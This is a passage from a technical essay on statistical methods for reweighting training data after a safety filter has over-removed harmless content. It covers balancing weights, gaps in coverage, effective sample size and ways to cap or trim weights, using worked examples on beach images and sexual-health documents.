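wᵢ = exp(θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(xᵢ) + … + θ_K φ_K(xᵢ)).

A linear probe's odds have the same form, but training by cross-entropy picks different coefficients. In the beach example, with gender and setting as features, the results are:

| Method | Women, all images | Beach, all images | Women, beach images |
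|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, cross-entropy | 49.4% | 9.9% | 27.6% |
| Entropy balancing | 50% | 10% | 28.1% |
| Entropy balancing, with "woman at the beach" as a third feature | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Target | 50% | 10% | 50% |

Entropy balancing matches every target average exactly, but it does almost nothing to balance a combination of features that has no target of its own. It also matches the targets for unwanted features, such as one that tracks nudity, so the target averages should come from data without violations.

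Imai and Ratkovic's covariate balancing propensity score, from 2014, keeps the usual logistic model but chooses its coefficients to satisfy balance. For a filter, this means the retained images, each weighted by 1/e, must match the original data on every feature. Robins and colleagues used the same equation in 2007 to show that plain regression, the unweighted method that performed best in the simulation, can also be seen as a weighting method. Its estimate equals a weighted average whose weights satisfy this balance condition, although some of those weights can be negative.

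A developer can get the same balance by changing only the classifier's loss, an approach that Zhao developed in 2019 under the name of tailored loss functions. Let r(x) be the estimated odds that the filter removes image x, with log r a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Then minimise

Σ r(x) over kept images − Σ log r(x) over removed images.

The slope with respect to the coefficient of φₖ is zero when

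Σ r(x) φₖ(x) over kept images = Σ φₖ(x) over removed images.

The kept images, weighted by r, then match the removed ones on every feature. Each kept image counts once for itself and r times for the removed images, which gives it a weight of S(1 + r). These weights balance the features, average one and never fall below S. The tailored loss also discourages extreme weights more strongly than cross-entropy does. For a kept image with estimated removal odds of 49, the tailored loss is 49, while cross-entropy is only 3.9.

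Hines and Miles show that such methods are closely related to ordinary classifiers. In their framework, Bregman–Riesz regression, both estimate a density ratio by minimising a measure of its error, and the choice of measure determines which errors are penalised most heavily. Cross-entropy corresponds to one measure. The loss above corresponds to another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the removed data as the target. Their software works with boosted trees, neural networks and kernel methods. They suggest that such methods have been slow to spread in causal inference partly because researchers don't observe a sample from the target distribution and have to construct one. A developer already has such a sample in its original data.

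Hines and Miles also list drawbacks of balancing weights. The weights may be far from the true density ratio if the list of features is too short, and they can become difficult to calculate if it is very long. Several methods also produce weights only for the examples they were fitted to, so a developer can't test the weights on held-out data or apply them to new images.

Kernel mean matching, from 2006, illustrates the last two problems. Kimura and Hino note that matching a finite list of averages need not give the true density ratio, even with unlimited data. Kernel mean matching instead uses a measure of similarity between pairs of examples, which in effect matches infinitely many averages. In its standard form, it has one unknown weight per retained example and needs a table of similarities between all pairs. For a million images, the table has a trillion entries and takes up 4 terabytes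 at four bytes per entry. For a billion images, it would be a million times larger.

Entropy balancing and tailored losses scale much better because the number of unknowns depends on the number of features. With an embedding of 512 numbers, the developer fits 513 coefficients, whether there are a million images or a billion. Each step of entropy balancing needs only weighted averages of the features, which many machines can compute in parallel. A developer can also fit the coefficients on a sample of several million images and then apply the formula to the rest in a single pass. A classifier with a tailored loss can be trained in small batches like any other, and it can be a neural network instead of a linear probe. The balance condition then applies to the features in the network's last layer, and only if training reaches the minimum.

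Robins and colleagues recommend fitting many different models when there are many features, because a wrong model can pass the usual tests. A developer could compare the weights from an ordinary classifier, a recalibrated one and a balancing method. If one method gives a kind of image a weight of 5 and another gives it 50, the developer would need to examine those images before training. Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence that the weights are right, because all three use the same features and none would account for a feature that was left out.

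## Finding content that reweighting cannot bring back

If the filter kept no images of some harmless kind, there is nothing to give more weight to, however accurate the classifier is.

Recommender systems have the same problem when they learn from logs of their own past choices, because the logs hold no information about choices the system never made. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) describes a case with rewards between −1 and 0 in which a good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy makes at least 60% of its choices among options the old system never tried, training may select it even with unlimited data, because untried options add zero, the best possible reward, to its estimate. Limiting large weights doesn't help, because the error is bias, not variance. Missing images likewise add nothing to the training loss, so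 the loss doesn't show whether a model draws them badly.

### Structural gaps and chance gaps

A structural gap arises when the filter removes everything of a kind. For example, every photograph in a guide to breast self-examination might score above its threshold. A chance gap arises when the filter would keep some images of a kind, but none in the dataset happened to survive. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, draw this distinction for medical studies and conclude that a larger sample can fix only chance gaps. If the filter keeps 2% of some kind of image, the chance that none survives is 36% with 50 such images in the original data and about 0.004% with 500. If the filter keeps none of that kind, adding more of them to the original data does not close the gap.

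A developer cannot tell from the counts alone which type of gap they have. Zivich and colleagues give an example in which all 15 people in one group received a treatment. If each person had a 1% chance of not receiving it, all 15 would still receive it 86% of the time. As a rough guide, if none of 300 images survived, the keep rate is probably below 1%, but it may not be zero.

Medical researchers need outside knowledge to tell whether a gap is structural, but a developer can run its filter on more images of the same kind and check the filter's scores. If all 300 images scored far above the threshold, the gap is probably structural. If many scored just above it, a larger collection would probably include some images that pass the filter.

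### Why rich features leave less overlap

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show how demanding overlap becomes as researchers add features. They study strict overlap, which requires every propensity score to stay a fixed distance η from both 0 and 1:

η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η.

Under this condition, no classifier can tell treated from untreated units with an accuracy above 1 − η. For a unit with propensity score e, the best guess is right with probability e or 1 − e, whichever is larger, and both are at most 1 − η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 90%. Hundreds of features together may predict treatment that accurately, though a single feature rarely does.

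The limit also applies to the total information that the features contain about treatment, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups. Each feature adds to this total or leaves it unchanged, but the maximum doesn't depend on the number of features. With groups of equal size and η = 0.1, the maximum is about 1.76, so 176 features that each added 0.01 of new information would exceed it. Differences between group averages must also shrink as features are added. For independent features with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference can be at most 0.84 with 10 features, 0.27 with 100 and 0.12 with 512.

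These limits are less restrictive when the features are strongly correlated, or when treatment depends on only a few of them. D'Amour and colleagues note that such assumptions rule out deterministic treatment rules, and a threshold filter is a deterministic rule.

Reweighting towards the original data needs only the lower limit on the keep rate, η. This limit puts no useful ceiling on a classifier's accuracy, but it does cap precision, because the filter cannot have removed more than a share 1 − η of any group of images the classifier picks out. If a classifier finds a group of held-out original images of which the filter removed 99%, the average keep rate in that group is 1%, so the developer cannot claim a minimum of 5%.

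A similar argument limits how much of the removed data can have look-alikes among the retained images. If a kind of image has a keep rate of 5%, the best classifier labels all such images "removed" and is wrong about the 5% that the filter kept, so there are 19 removed images for every error. This ratio is lower at higher keep rates. Suppose a filter removes 5% of the data and a classifier using the embedding predicts its decisions with an error rate of 0.1%. Removed images whose kinds have keep rates of at least 5% can then make up at most 19 × 0.1% = 1.9% of the data. The rest, at least 3.1% of the data and 62% of what the filter removed, has few or no retained look-alikes. Much of it may be violations that the developer wants removed, but some may be harmless images.

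Rich features can also make overlap look worse than it is. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated a treatment that depended on a single hidden variable, with good overlap by design. The analyst saw only a large set of sparse features related to that variable, like the words in a document. Many estimated propensity scores fell below 0.03 or above 0.97, and the share of such scores grew with the number of features.

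Their remedy is to select a small set of words that still accounts for the bias. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) similarly learns a representation of text that discards enough information to avoid the problem. For a filter, this is safe only if the discarded details don't matter to users. If the features no longer distinguish sunbathers from surfers, the calculation will miss a gap that is still in the data. A developer should therefore use finer features to look for gaps than to compute the weights.

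### Ways to find gaps

The most direct check is for the developer to cluster the original images by their embeddings and calculate the keep rate of each cluster. It has to form the clusters before filtering, because a kind of image that the filter removed completely would have no cluster in the retained data. It should also calculate keep rates for named attributes and their combinations. People then look at removed images from the clusters with the lowest keep rates to see whether they are violations or were removed by mistake.

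An unlabelled cluster gives little information about what is missing. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) uses decision trees to find regions without overlap, because detecting a violation does not by itself help an analyst understand it. A tree built on readable attributes instead of embedding numbers could describe a gap as, for example, "drawings of people, indoors, without clothes".

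Another check compares histograms of the estimated keep rate for kept and removed images. These estimates should come from a classifier that uses the features, not from the filter's own score, which separates the two groups perfectly by construction. If many removed images have lower estimates than almost any kept image, they probably have no close substitutes. Overlapping histograms are weaker evidence that substitutes exist. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) gives a medical example in which the scores run from 0.044 to 0.759 and the two groups' curves nearly coincide, and calls this reassuring rather than conclusive. A histogram reduces each image to one number, so a rare kind of image that the filter removed entirely can have the same estimated keep rate as a common kind with many kept images.

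*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) suggests a quick alternative, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. The test is a poor guide here because tests of this kind cannot show whether part of a distribution has disappeared or only become rarer, as Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. Every uneven filter makes some content rarer, and with millions of images the test would detect even a trivial shift.

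Nearest neighbours give a more concrete answer. In the earlier example of a filter that removed 49,900 images, labellers found about 4,000 harmless ones in a random sample of 5,000. For each harmless image, the developer measures the distance in embedding space to the nearest retained image. For comparison, it does the same for several thousand held-out retained images, measuring the distance from each to its nearest neighbour among the other retained images. If 600 of the 4,000 harmless images are further from their neighbours than 99% of the comparison images are from theirs, about 6,000 harmless images in the full removed set probably lack a good substitute. People should also look at some of the close pairs, because the nearest retained image may be a violation that the filter missed.

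### What the average weight reveals

Correct weights contain a measure of the missing content. With the density ratio p(x)/q(x) as the weight, the average over the retained data is

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] = Σ p(x), summed only where q(x) > 0.

The sum on the right is the share of the target that the retained data cover, so it equals 1 if they cover everything. If the filter in the cats-and-dogs example had removed every dog and half the cats, S would be 0.25 and each remaining cat would have a weight of 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. The average weight would therefore also be 0.5, which means that half of the target is missing.

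*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) uses this calculation to judge whether old data from an advertising system can predict the effect of a new setting. It first sets weights above a chosen limit to zero, so that barely covered regions also count as missing. If the average weight is then 0.95 and the loss on any example lies between 0 and M, the missing 5% can add at most 0.05M to the average loss. A separate calculation gives the uncertainty due to sample size. If most of the uncertainty comes from missing coverage, the developer needs to collect different data rather than more of the same kind.

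The check fails if the method forces the weights to average one. Dividing the weights by their average does this, and so do entropy balancing and the tailored loss. Suppose the filter in the beach example removes all 50,000 images of women at the beach and nothing else. The table compares the correct weights with those from entropy balancing on gender and setting.

| Kind of image | Original | Retained | Correct weight | Entropy balancing |
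|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women at the beach | 50,000 | 0 | – | – |
| Women elsewhere | 450,000 | 450,000 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Men at the beach | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Men elsewhere | 450,000 | 450,000 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average over retained images | | | 0.95 | 1 |

After entropy balancing, women make up exactly half of the weighted data and beach images exactly a tenth, yet no image shows a woman at the beach. The only sign that these images are missing is the weight of 0.84, which is impossible when S is 0.95.

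A simple classifier can hide a gap in the same way, by extrapolating from neighbouring groups. In the example from Zivich and colleagues, a logistic regression that adds up the effects of the two variables estimates that the 15 people had about a 6% chance of going untreated, although all of them were treated. A random forest gave similar estimates when each of its final groups had to contain at least 10 people. With a minimum of five, it could estimate the chance as zero, which exposed the gap.

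The average weight also can't reliably detect small gaps. If a missing kind of image makes up 0.01% of the target, the average falls only to 0.9999, while chance alone moves it by about 0.001 in a sample of a million images whose weights have a standard deviation of 1. An average well below one is a good reason to look for missing content, but rare subjects can be missing even when the average is close to one.

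### Narrowing the claim or refilling the gap

The easiest response is to leave the missing kinds of content out of the target and say so, but this doesn't help users who want that content, such as medical photographs of the body.

How much those users lose depends on what the model can infer from other images. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained only on points in the left two of four squares. It does well on all four squares if the right two follow the same pattern, but if they follow the opposite pattern, its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Similarly, an image generator trained on pictures of women in cities and men at the beach can probably draw a woman at the beach, but it is much less likely to infer what a mastectomy scar looks like.

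People can refill a gap with real images by reviewing the removed data and returning the harmless images. If a filter removes 5% of 400 million images and each takes ten seconds to check, reviewing them all would take one full-time reviewer about 28 years, much of it spent looking at disturbing material. Reviewers could also let violations back in. In the example with 49,900 removed images, wrongly accepting 1% of the violations would roughly double the number in the data. It makes more sense to review only the clusters where the earlier checks found harmless images without substitutes.

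Fang and colleagues offer a way to weight the returned images. Their method splits a small validation set, drawn from the target, into two parts. It uses the examples that resemble the training data to estimate weights as usual, and adds the rest directly to the training data with a total weight equal to their share of the target. In the beach example, the missing images make up 5% of the target. If reviewers recover 2,000 of the 50,000, each has to count as 25 images to restore the full share, which increases the risk that the model memorises them.

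In one experiment, a network learned to tell odd from even digits using a training set that contained only the digits 0 to 3 and a validation set with two examples of each of the ten digits. The method generally outperformed ordinary importance weighting in this and similar tests. Treating missing kinds as covered did more harm than the opposite mistake. Fang and colleagues warn that the validation set must match the target exactly and cannot be very small. They also use the added examples for both training and validation, which may inflate the results for missing kinds. These were small classification tasks, so the results may not carry over to image generators.

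If the removed data contain too few harmless images, a developer can collect substitutes elsewhere, for example from medical publishers or museums. These images may differ from web images in style and quality, and the model may learn those differences along with the subject. Synthetic substitutes have a more basic problem, because a generator trained only on the retained data has the same gap, and one trained on other data produces images that reflect what it learned about the subject, including any errors.

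### Loosening or splitting the filter

Two companies responded to lost content by changing their filters. Stability AI screened the training data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 with an adult-content filter from LAION, an organisation that publishes large image datasets. The company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good images of people. Within weeks, the company released version 2.1, with a less aggressive filter that produced fewer false positives.

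LAION's filter estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. According to Microsoft's model card, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, version 2.1 started from a version 2.0 model and trained for another 55,000 steps with a threshold of 0.1, then for 155,000 steps with a threshold of 0.98. The later training could therefore include an image with an estimated 90% probability of being unsafe. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands, but the new version also had more data and more training, so the looser filter may not explain all of the improvement. Neither source reports how many images of people the first filter removed or whether unsafe output increased.

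For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific filters for important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The company credited the change with reducing the bias against generating women, but gave no figures. An early version of DALL·E 3 still sometimes produced suggestive images, especially of women, from harmless prompts. OpenAI did not attribute this to the looser filters. It added safeguards, including a classifier that checks every generated image.

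Splitting a filter works best when the harmful and harmless images in a broad category look different enough for a narrow classifier to separate. When they don't, any threshold removes harmless images or lets harmful ones through.

### Keeping borderline images at random

A developer can also decide at random whether to keep borderline images. The filter still removes every image with a very high score and keeps every image with a low one, but it keeps each image in between with a probability of, say, 10%, which the developer records with the image. The correct weight for a borderline image is then S/0.10, and no classifier has to estimate it. Richer features also cannot reopen the gap, because the random draw doesn't depend on what the image shows.

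*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* tested a similar idea on the search engine Bing. The researchers randomly varied the minimum score that an advertisement needed to appear in the main column, and collected data from 22 million results pages over five weeks. By reweighting these data, they predicted the effects of lowering the minimum by about 18%, and a separate test confirmed their predictions. The randomisation slightly increased the number of advertisements per page but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

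The main drawback of having a safety filter keep some borderline images at random is that it lets in violations. Suppose 20,000 images are borderline and 2,000 of them are violations. If the filter keeps each image with a 10% chance, about 1,800 harmless images and 200 violations remain. With tenfold weights, those 200 violations count as 2,000, as if the developer had kept the whole borderline group. The developer can avoid this by having people review the 2,000 retained images before training. If the reviewers find and remove all the violations, the remaining 1,800 images represent all 18,000 harmless ones, and the reviewers have looked at only a tenth of the group.

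Random retention can still remove a rare subject entirely by chance. If only ten borderline images show the subject and each is kept with a probability of 10%, there is a 35% chance that none survives. Raising the probability to 50% reduces that chance to 0.1%. The developer can choose higher probabilities for rare subjects as long as it records them.

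## Limiting extreme weights

When a filter keeps only a few documents on a harmless subject, reweighting can restore the subject's share of the data, but those documents may need very large weights. Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 documents, 10,000 of them about sexual health. The filter keeps 1% of those and 97% of the rest, which leaves 100 documents about sexual health and 960,300 others, so the overall share kept is S = 0.9604. Each of the 100 needs a weight of 0.9604/0.01, or about 96, and each of the others needs 0.9604/0.97, or about 0.99.

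With these weights, sexual health again makes up 1% of the data, but the model learns about it from only 100 documents, which it may memorise. If 20% of the original documents on sexual health were about contraception, the share among 100 documents kept at random would typically be off by 4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points in a sample of 10,000. The weights cannot correct this error, because all 100 documents have the same weight.

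### Effective sample size

The usual measure of lost precision is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision as the weighted set:

ESS = (Σw)²/Σw².

If the n weights average one, the effective sample size is n/(1 + Var(w)), where Var(w) is the variance of the weights. It equals n when all weights are equal and shrinks as they spread out. The formula assumes that the outcome, here the training loss, varies about equally at every weight.

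In the example the variance is 0.94, so the effective sample size is 960,400/1.94, or about 495,000, which is 52% of the retained data. Calculated separately, it is 100 for sexual health, which originally had 10,000 documents, and 960,300 for the other documents. The overall figure of 52% may make weights as large as 96 seem acceptable, but it doesn't describe the loss of precision in either group.

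Rarer subjects hardly affect the overall effective sample size (ESS). When the weights are correct, n/ESS equals the average weight over the original data, so each subject contributes its original share times its weight. Sexual health contributes 1% × 96 = 0.96 of the total of 1.94. A subject with 100 original documents and only one left after filtering would contribute about 0.01. If it were the only heavily filtered subject, the overall ESS would be about 99% of n, even though one document represented the whole subject. A developer therefore needs to calculate the ESS separately for each subject that matters.

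The overall figure can even favour the wrong weights. Liu and colleagues compared blood lead levels in smokers and non-smokers, and their effective sample sizes were:

| Weights | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 679 | 2,661 | 3,340 |
| Inverse probability | 197.9 | 2,480.6 | 2,678.5 |
| Overlap | 622.0 | 1,526.7 | 2,148.7 |

Overlap weights have the smaller total, but the precision of the comparison depends mostly on the smaller group. If blood lead varies equally in both groups, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/197.9 + 1/2,480.6 with inverse probability weights and to 1/622.0 + 1/1,526.7 with overlap weights, so overlap weights lower the variance by almost 60%.

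A single person can dominate a weighted group. Li and colleagues compared medical spending by White and Asian Americans, and one woman accounted for 32.9% of the total statistical weight of the 1,446 Asian respondents. Her body mass index of 55.4 was the highest among them. Her 32.9% share alone limits the group's effective sample size to 1/0.329², or about 9. The weights were supposed to make the two groups alike, but they left several characteristics, including body mass index, further apart than they were without weighting.

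According to *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, medical studies usually prefer "stabilised" weights, which have a probability in the numerator as well as the denominator. For a filter, S already serves as the numerator, and it cancels in the formula for the effective sample size.

### Capping the weights

Truncation, or capping, lowers every weight above a limit c to c:

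w′ = min(w, c).

*A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* gives the equivalent rule for propensity scores, which raises any score below a small number ε to ε. In the example, capping weights at 10 has the same effect as raising every keep rate below 9.6% to 9.6%.

If a kind of document has a correct weight w above the cap c, it regains only about c/w of its share. With a cap of 10, the 100 documents on sexual health count as 1,000 instead of 9,604, and their share of the weighted data falls from 1.0% to about 0.1%. The overall effective sample size rises from 52% to 99%, even though there are still only 100 documents on the subject. A developer who checked only the effective sample size would miss the subject's lost share and think the cap a great success.

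Developers should be especially careful with caps based on percentiles. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, which covers genetic studies whose participants don't represent the population, describes lowering the largest 1% of weights to the 99th percentile as common. In the example, the 100 documents are 0.01% of the retained data, so the 99th percentile of the weights is 0.99. This cap would give every document the same weight and remove the whole correction.

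The weight that a cap removes can go to similar documents. Suppose 40,000 of the other documents cover related subjects, such as pregnancy, and the filter keeps 38,800 of them. A cap of 10 removes a total weight of 8,604 from the documents on sexual health. Spreading that weight over the 38,800 related documents raises their weights from 0.99 to 1.21. Sexual health and the related subjects together then regain their full 5% share, although sexual health alone remains below its own full share.

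Although Liu and colleagues distinguish capping from a change of target, their conclusion in effect treats it as one. The distinction suits a study that estimates one number, because the true value is fixed and the cap moves the estimate away from it. In training, the weighted mix is itself what the model learns to imitate, so a cap changes the target. The new target is the original distribution multiplied by

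h = min(1, ec/S),

where e is the keep rate.

### Excluding documents with low keep rates

Trimming sets the weight to zero for any kind of document with a keep rate below a threshold α. At a threshold of 0.1, it would remove the 100 documents on sexual health, leaving the subject with less coverage than if no weights were used.

The threshold of 0.1 comes from 2009 work by Crump and colleagues. According to Matsouaka and Zhou, Crump and colleagues looked for the threshold that minimises the variance of an estimated treatment effect, and found that excluding scores outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 was close to optimal. Matsouaka and Zhou object that researchers don't apply the rule consistently and that estimates can remain imprecise with it. They also warn that researchers can cherry-pick because they are free to choose the threshold.

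*PSweight* (Zhou, Tong and colleagues, 2020) describes a software package that calculates the threshold from the data by minimising the variance, so the analyst doesn't have to pick a number. This would be a mistake for a developer. With only one group to weight, and a loss that varies equally across subjects, minimising the variance means dropping every kind of example whose weight is more than twice the average weight of the target examples that remain. In the earlier beach example, images of women at the beach have a weight of 3.17 and the limit is about 1.9, so the rule would delete the images that the developer wanted to restore, even though the filter kept 30% of them.

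A sharp threshold also makes the weights unstable. If a refitted classifier lowers a keep rate from 0.101 to 0.099, the weight drops from about 9.5 to zero. Yang and Ding (2017), in *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores*, replace the step with a slope. With only a lower limit, their weight becomes

w′ = Φ((e − α)/ε) × S/e,

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and ε sets the width of the slope. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, a kind of document with a keep rate of 12% retains 84% of its weight, one at 10% retains half, and one at 8% retains 16%. At 1%, almost nothing remains. A wide slope reduces variance, and a narrow one stays closer to the population that sharp trimming targets.

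Yang and Ding wanted smooth trimming to work with the usual methods of calculating uncertainty, and they did not expect it to correct a wrong propensity model. In their hardest simulation, with 500 people and a wrong propensity model, the correct answer was 5.96, but sharp trimming gave 8.93 on average and smooth trimming gave 8.94.

### Flattening and overlap weights

In 2000, the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed raising the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1:

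w′ = w^λ.

A power of 1 gives the full weights and a power of 0 gives no weighting. Since w = p/q, raising the weights to a power λ gives the weighted data a distribution proportional to p^λ q^(1−λ), which lies between those of the original and the retained data. Flattening spreads the bias over every kind of document. For example, a power of 0.5 reduces a weight of 4 to 2, while a cap of 10 leaves it unchanged. Platt scaling, the recalibration method described earlier, also raises weights to a power, but it chooses the power that makes the classifier's probabilities accurate. Shimodaira's method applies only part of the correction in order to reduce variance.

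Overlap weights give each treated patient a weight of 1 − e and each untreated patient a weight of e, where e is the patient's estimated chance of being treated, so no weight exceeds 1. Li and colleagues proved that these weights minimise the variance of the comparison in large samples if the outcome has the same variance for all patients. A developer weights only the retained documents, and each would get a weight of 1 − e, which here is the estimated chance that the filter removes a document of its kind.

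The proof does not carry over to a single group. There, the variance of a weighted average is proportional to

Σ p h²/e divided by (Σ p h)²,

which is smallest when h = e. Every weight h/e then equals 1, so the way to minimise variance is not to reweight at all. Overlap weights from a logistic model also balance treated and untreated patients exactly on every feature in the model. For a filter, this would mean matching the retained documents to a reweighted version of the removed ones, which is not a target that any developer is likely to want.

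The table applies each method to the example.

| Method | Formula | Weight of sexual health relative to other documents | Sexual health, share of weighted data | Overall effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Full weights | S/e | 97 | 1.0% | 52% |
| Cap at 10 | min(S/e, 10) | 10 | 0.1% | 99% |
| Trimming, α = 0.1 | S/e if e ≥ 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
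| Power of 0.8 | (S/e)^0.8 | 39 | 0.4% | 87% |
| Power of 0.5 | (S/e)^0.5 | 9.8 | 0.1% | 99% |
| Overlap weights | 1 − e | 33 | 0.3% | 90% |

Overlap weights do fairly well here only because all the other documents have the same keep rate of 97%. As in the bare-skin example, they would give zero weight to any kind of document that the filter always keeps.

Liu and colleagues also describe methods that weight only one group so that it resembles the other. For a filter, that means weighting each retained document by (1 − e)/e to represent the removed ones. The overlap version of this weight is (1 − e)², which never exceeds 1. If the developer adds it to a weight of 1 for the document itself, the large majority of documents keep their influence. But a document on sexual health then counts 1.98 times instead of 100, and the subject's share of the data recovers to only 0.02%.

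### When caps help

Capping large weights helps most when those weights are wrong. *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* tested caps on simulated studies of 500 people in which only the untreated group was weighted, much as a developer weights only the retained data. In the most complex scenario, logistic regression without a cap gave a bias of 30.3%. Lowering the largest 13% of weights to the 87th percentile reduced the bias to 6.5%. For random forests, the best cap reduced the bias only from 11.6% to 9.0%, and for boosted trees, no cap reduced the bias in any scenario.

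Random forests had produced almost as many large weights as logistic regression. In that scenario, the largest 5% of weights added up to 80.6 for random forests and 82.3 for logistic regression. If large weights alone had caused the bias, capping should have helped both methods about equally. The study concludes that the main problem was the logistic model, which left out curved effects and combinations of variables, and advises analysts to improve the model before capping weights.

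The researchers could identify the best cap only because they had set the true effect themselves. For every method, capping beyond the best level increased the bias substantially, while the standard error kept falling. A smaller standard error is therefore not evidence that a cap is at the right level.

Analysts who don't know the truth can try several caps and see how much the answer changes. In 2008, the epidemiologists Cole and Hernán presented truncation as an informal way to trade bias against precision, and illustrated the trade-off with progressively lower caps. At the lowest possible cap all weights are equal, so the series runs from the fully weighted result to the unweighted one. Li and colleagues did something similar for the difference in yearly medical spending between White and Hispanic Americans:

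| Range of propensity scores | Scores outside the range moved to its limits | People outside the range excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (no limit) | $699 | $699 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | $676 | $611 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | $1,028 | $1,326 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | $1,380 | $1,171 |

The estimate about doubles, depending on a choice that many studies would mention in a single line. Without weights the difference was $2,599.

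Caps become harder to justify as the data grow. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, a paper on weighting patients in one clinical trial to resemble those in another, predicts that capping weights will improve efficiency less in larger samples, so the added bias may outweigh the gain. If the example had 100 million documents instead of one million, 10,000 documents on sexual health would remain after filtering. A cap of 10 would still cut the subject's share by nine tenths, with much less benefit.

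Liu and colleagues tested many of these methods under poor overlap, in 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 people each. With a correct model, the 95% confidence intervals for the conventional targets (everyone, the treated or the untreated) contained the true effect less often than they should. Intervals for the capped, trimmed and overlap targets contained it about as often as they should. However, as in the earlier simulations of limited overlap, each method was judged only against its own target. With a wrong model, most of the intervals were unreliable for every type of target. Combining several models, including the correct one, helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

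### Checking the tail of the weights

Pareto smoothing, developed for Bayesian statistics, adjusts the largest weights and also measures how unreliable they are. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) describes the procedure. The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a curve for the tails of distributions, to the M largest of n weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n. It then replaces these M weights with the values expected from the fitted curve, capped at the largest original weight, and leaves the rest unchanged. For the 960,400 retained documents, M would be 2,940.

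The fit also gives a number k̂, which describes how slowly large weights become rarer. In the tail, the share of weights above a value t falls roughly as t^(−1/k). With k = 0.5, doubling t leaves a quarter as many weights above it, and with k = 0.7 more than a third. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives these guidelines:

| k̂ | Reliability of weighted averages |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Very stable, with or without smoothing or caps |
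| 1/3 to 0.5 | Errors grow without smoothing or caps as k̂ nears 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Usable with smoothing |
| Above 0.7 | Unreliable even with smoothing |

It also recommends calculating k̂ for the weights multiplied by the quantity of interest. For a developer, this product is weight times training loss, and its k̂ would help show whether a few documents are both heavily weighted and hard for the model to predict.

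Smoothing does not fix a lack of overlap. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) notes that no change to the weights can make up for a sampled distribution that is too far from the target, but that k̂ can reveal the problem. A developer could calculate k̂ for increasingly detailed classifiers. If k̂ keeps rising, the finer classifiers are probably either finding kinds of document that the filter almost entirely removed or making larger errors.

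A low k̂ doesn't guarantee that every subject has enough documents. The 100 documents on sexual health all have the same weight, so there is no tail to measure within that group. Calculating the effective sample size for each subject would reveal the shortage.

### Finding the cause before capping

The effect of capping a weight of 96 depends heavily on whether that weight is correct. To check this, the developer can take 1,000 original documents on sexual health and count how many the filter kept. If it kept about 100, the keep rate is 10% and the correct weight is 9.6. In that case, the classifier is wrong, and a cap of 10 happens to give nearly the right weight for this subject. Recalibrating or refitting the classifier would also correct the weights for other subjects, including those that are too low.

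If the filter kept about 10 of the 1,000, the weight of 96 is correct and the problem is poor overlap. A cap then removes nine tenths of the subject's share without adding any information about it. Returning 900 harmless documents from the removed data would help more. The 1,000 documents on sexual health would then have a weight of 9.6 each, and the subject would regain its full share without a cap.

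The developer should also read the 100 documents, which takes a few hours at most. The numbers are almost the same as in the earlier example, where 100 violations passed the filter and got weights of 95. If these documents are also violations, the developer should delete them, because each would still count ten times under a cap of 10.

Sometimes a cap is still the best option, for instance when the removed data contain few harmless documents on the subject and the developer doesn't want to rely so heavily on 100 survivors. The developer should then publish the cap along with its effects. *Association between asthma and juvenile idiopathic arthritis in children*, a study of about 170,000 children, is a good model. It reports its main result with three versions of the weights:

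| Weights | Odds ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2.10 | 27,691 (16.3%) |
| Trimmed at the 1st and 99th percentiles | 2.22 | 35,231 (20.8%) |
| Capped at 30 | 2.18 | 33,416 (19.7%) |

Readers can see that the choice hardly affects the conclusion. A developer would need a similar table for each important subject, showing the subject's share of the weighted data instead of the odds ratio. For sexual health, the table would show a share of 1.0% without a cap and 0.1% with a cap of 10, both based on 100 documents.

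## Checking the weighted data before training

A new cap or a refitted classifier changes the whole mix of the weighted data, so the developer needs to check it each time. The most useful checks need only the data and some human labelling, so they cost far less than training a large model and discovering a problem in its output.

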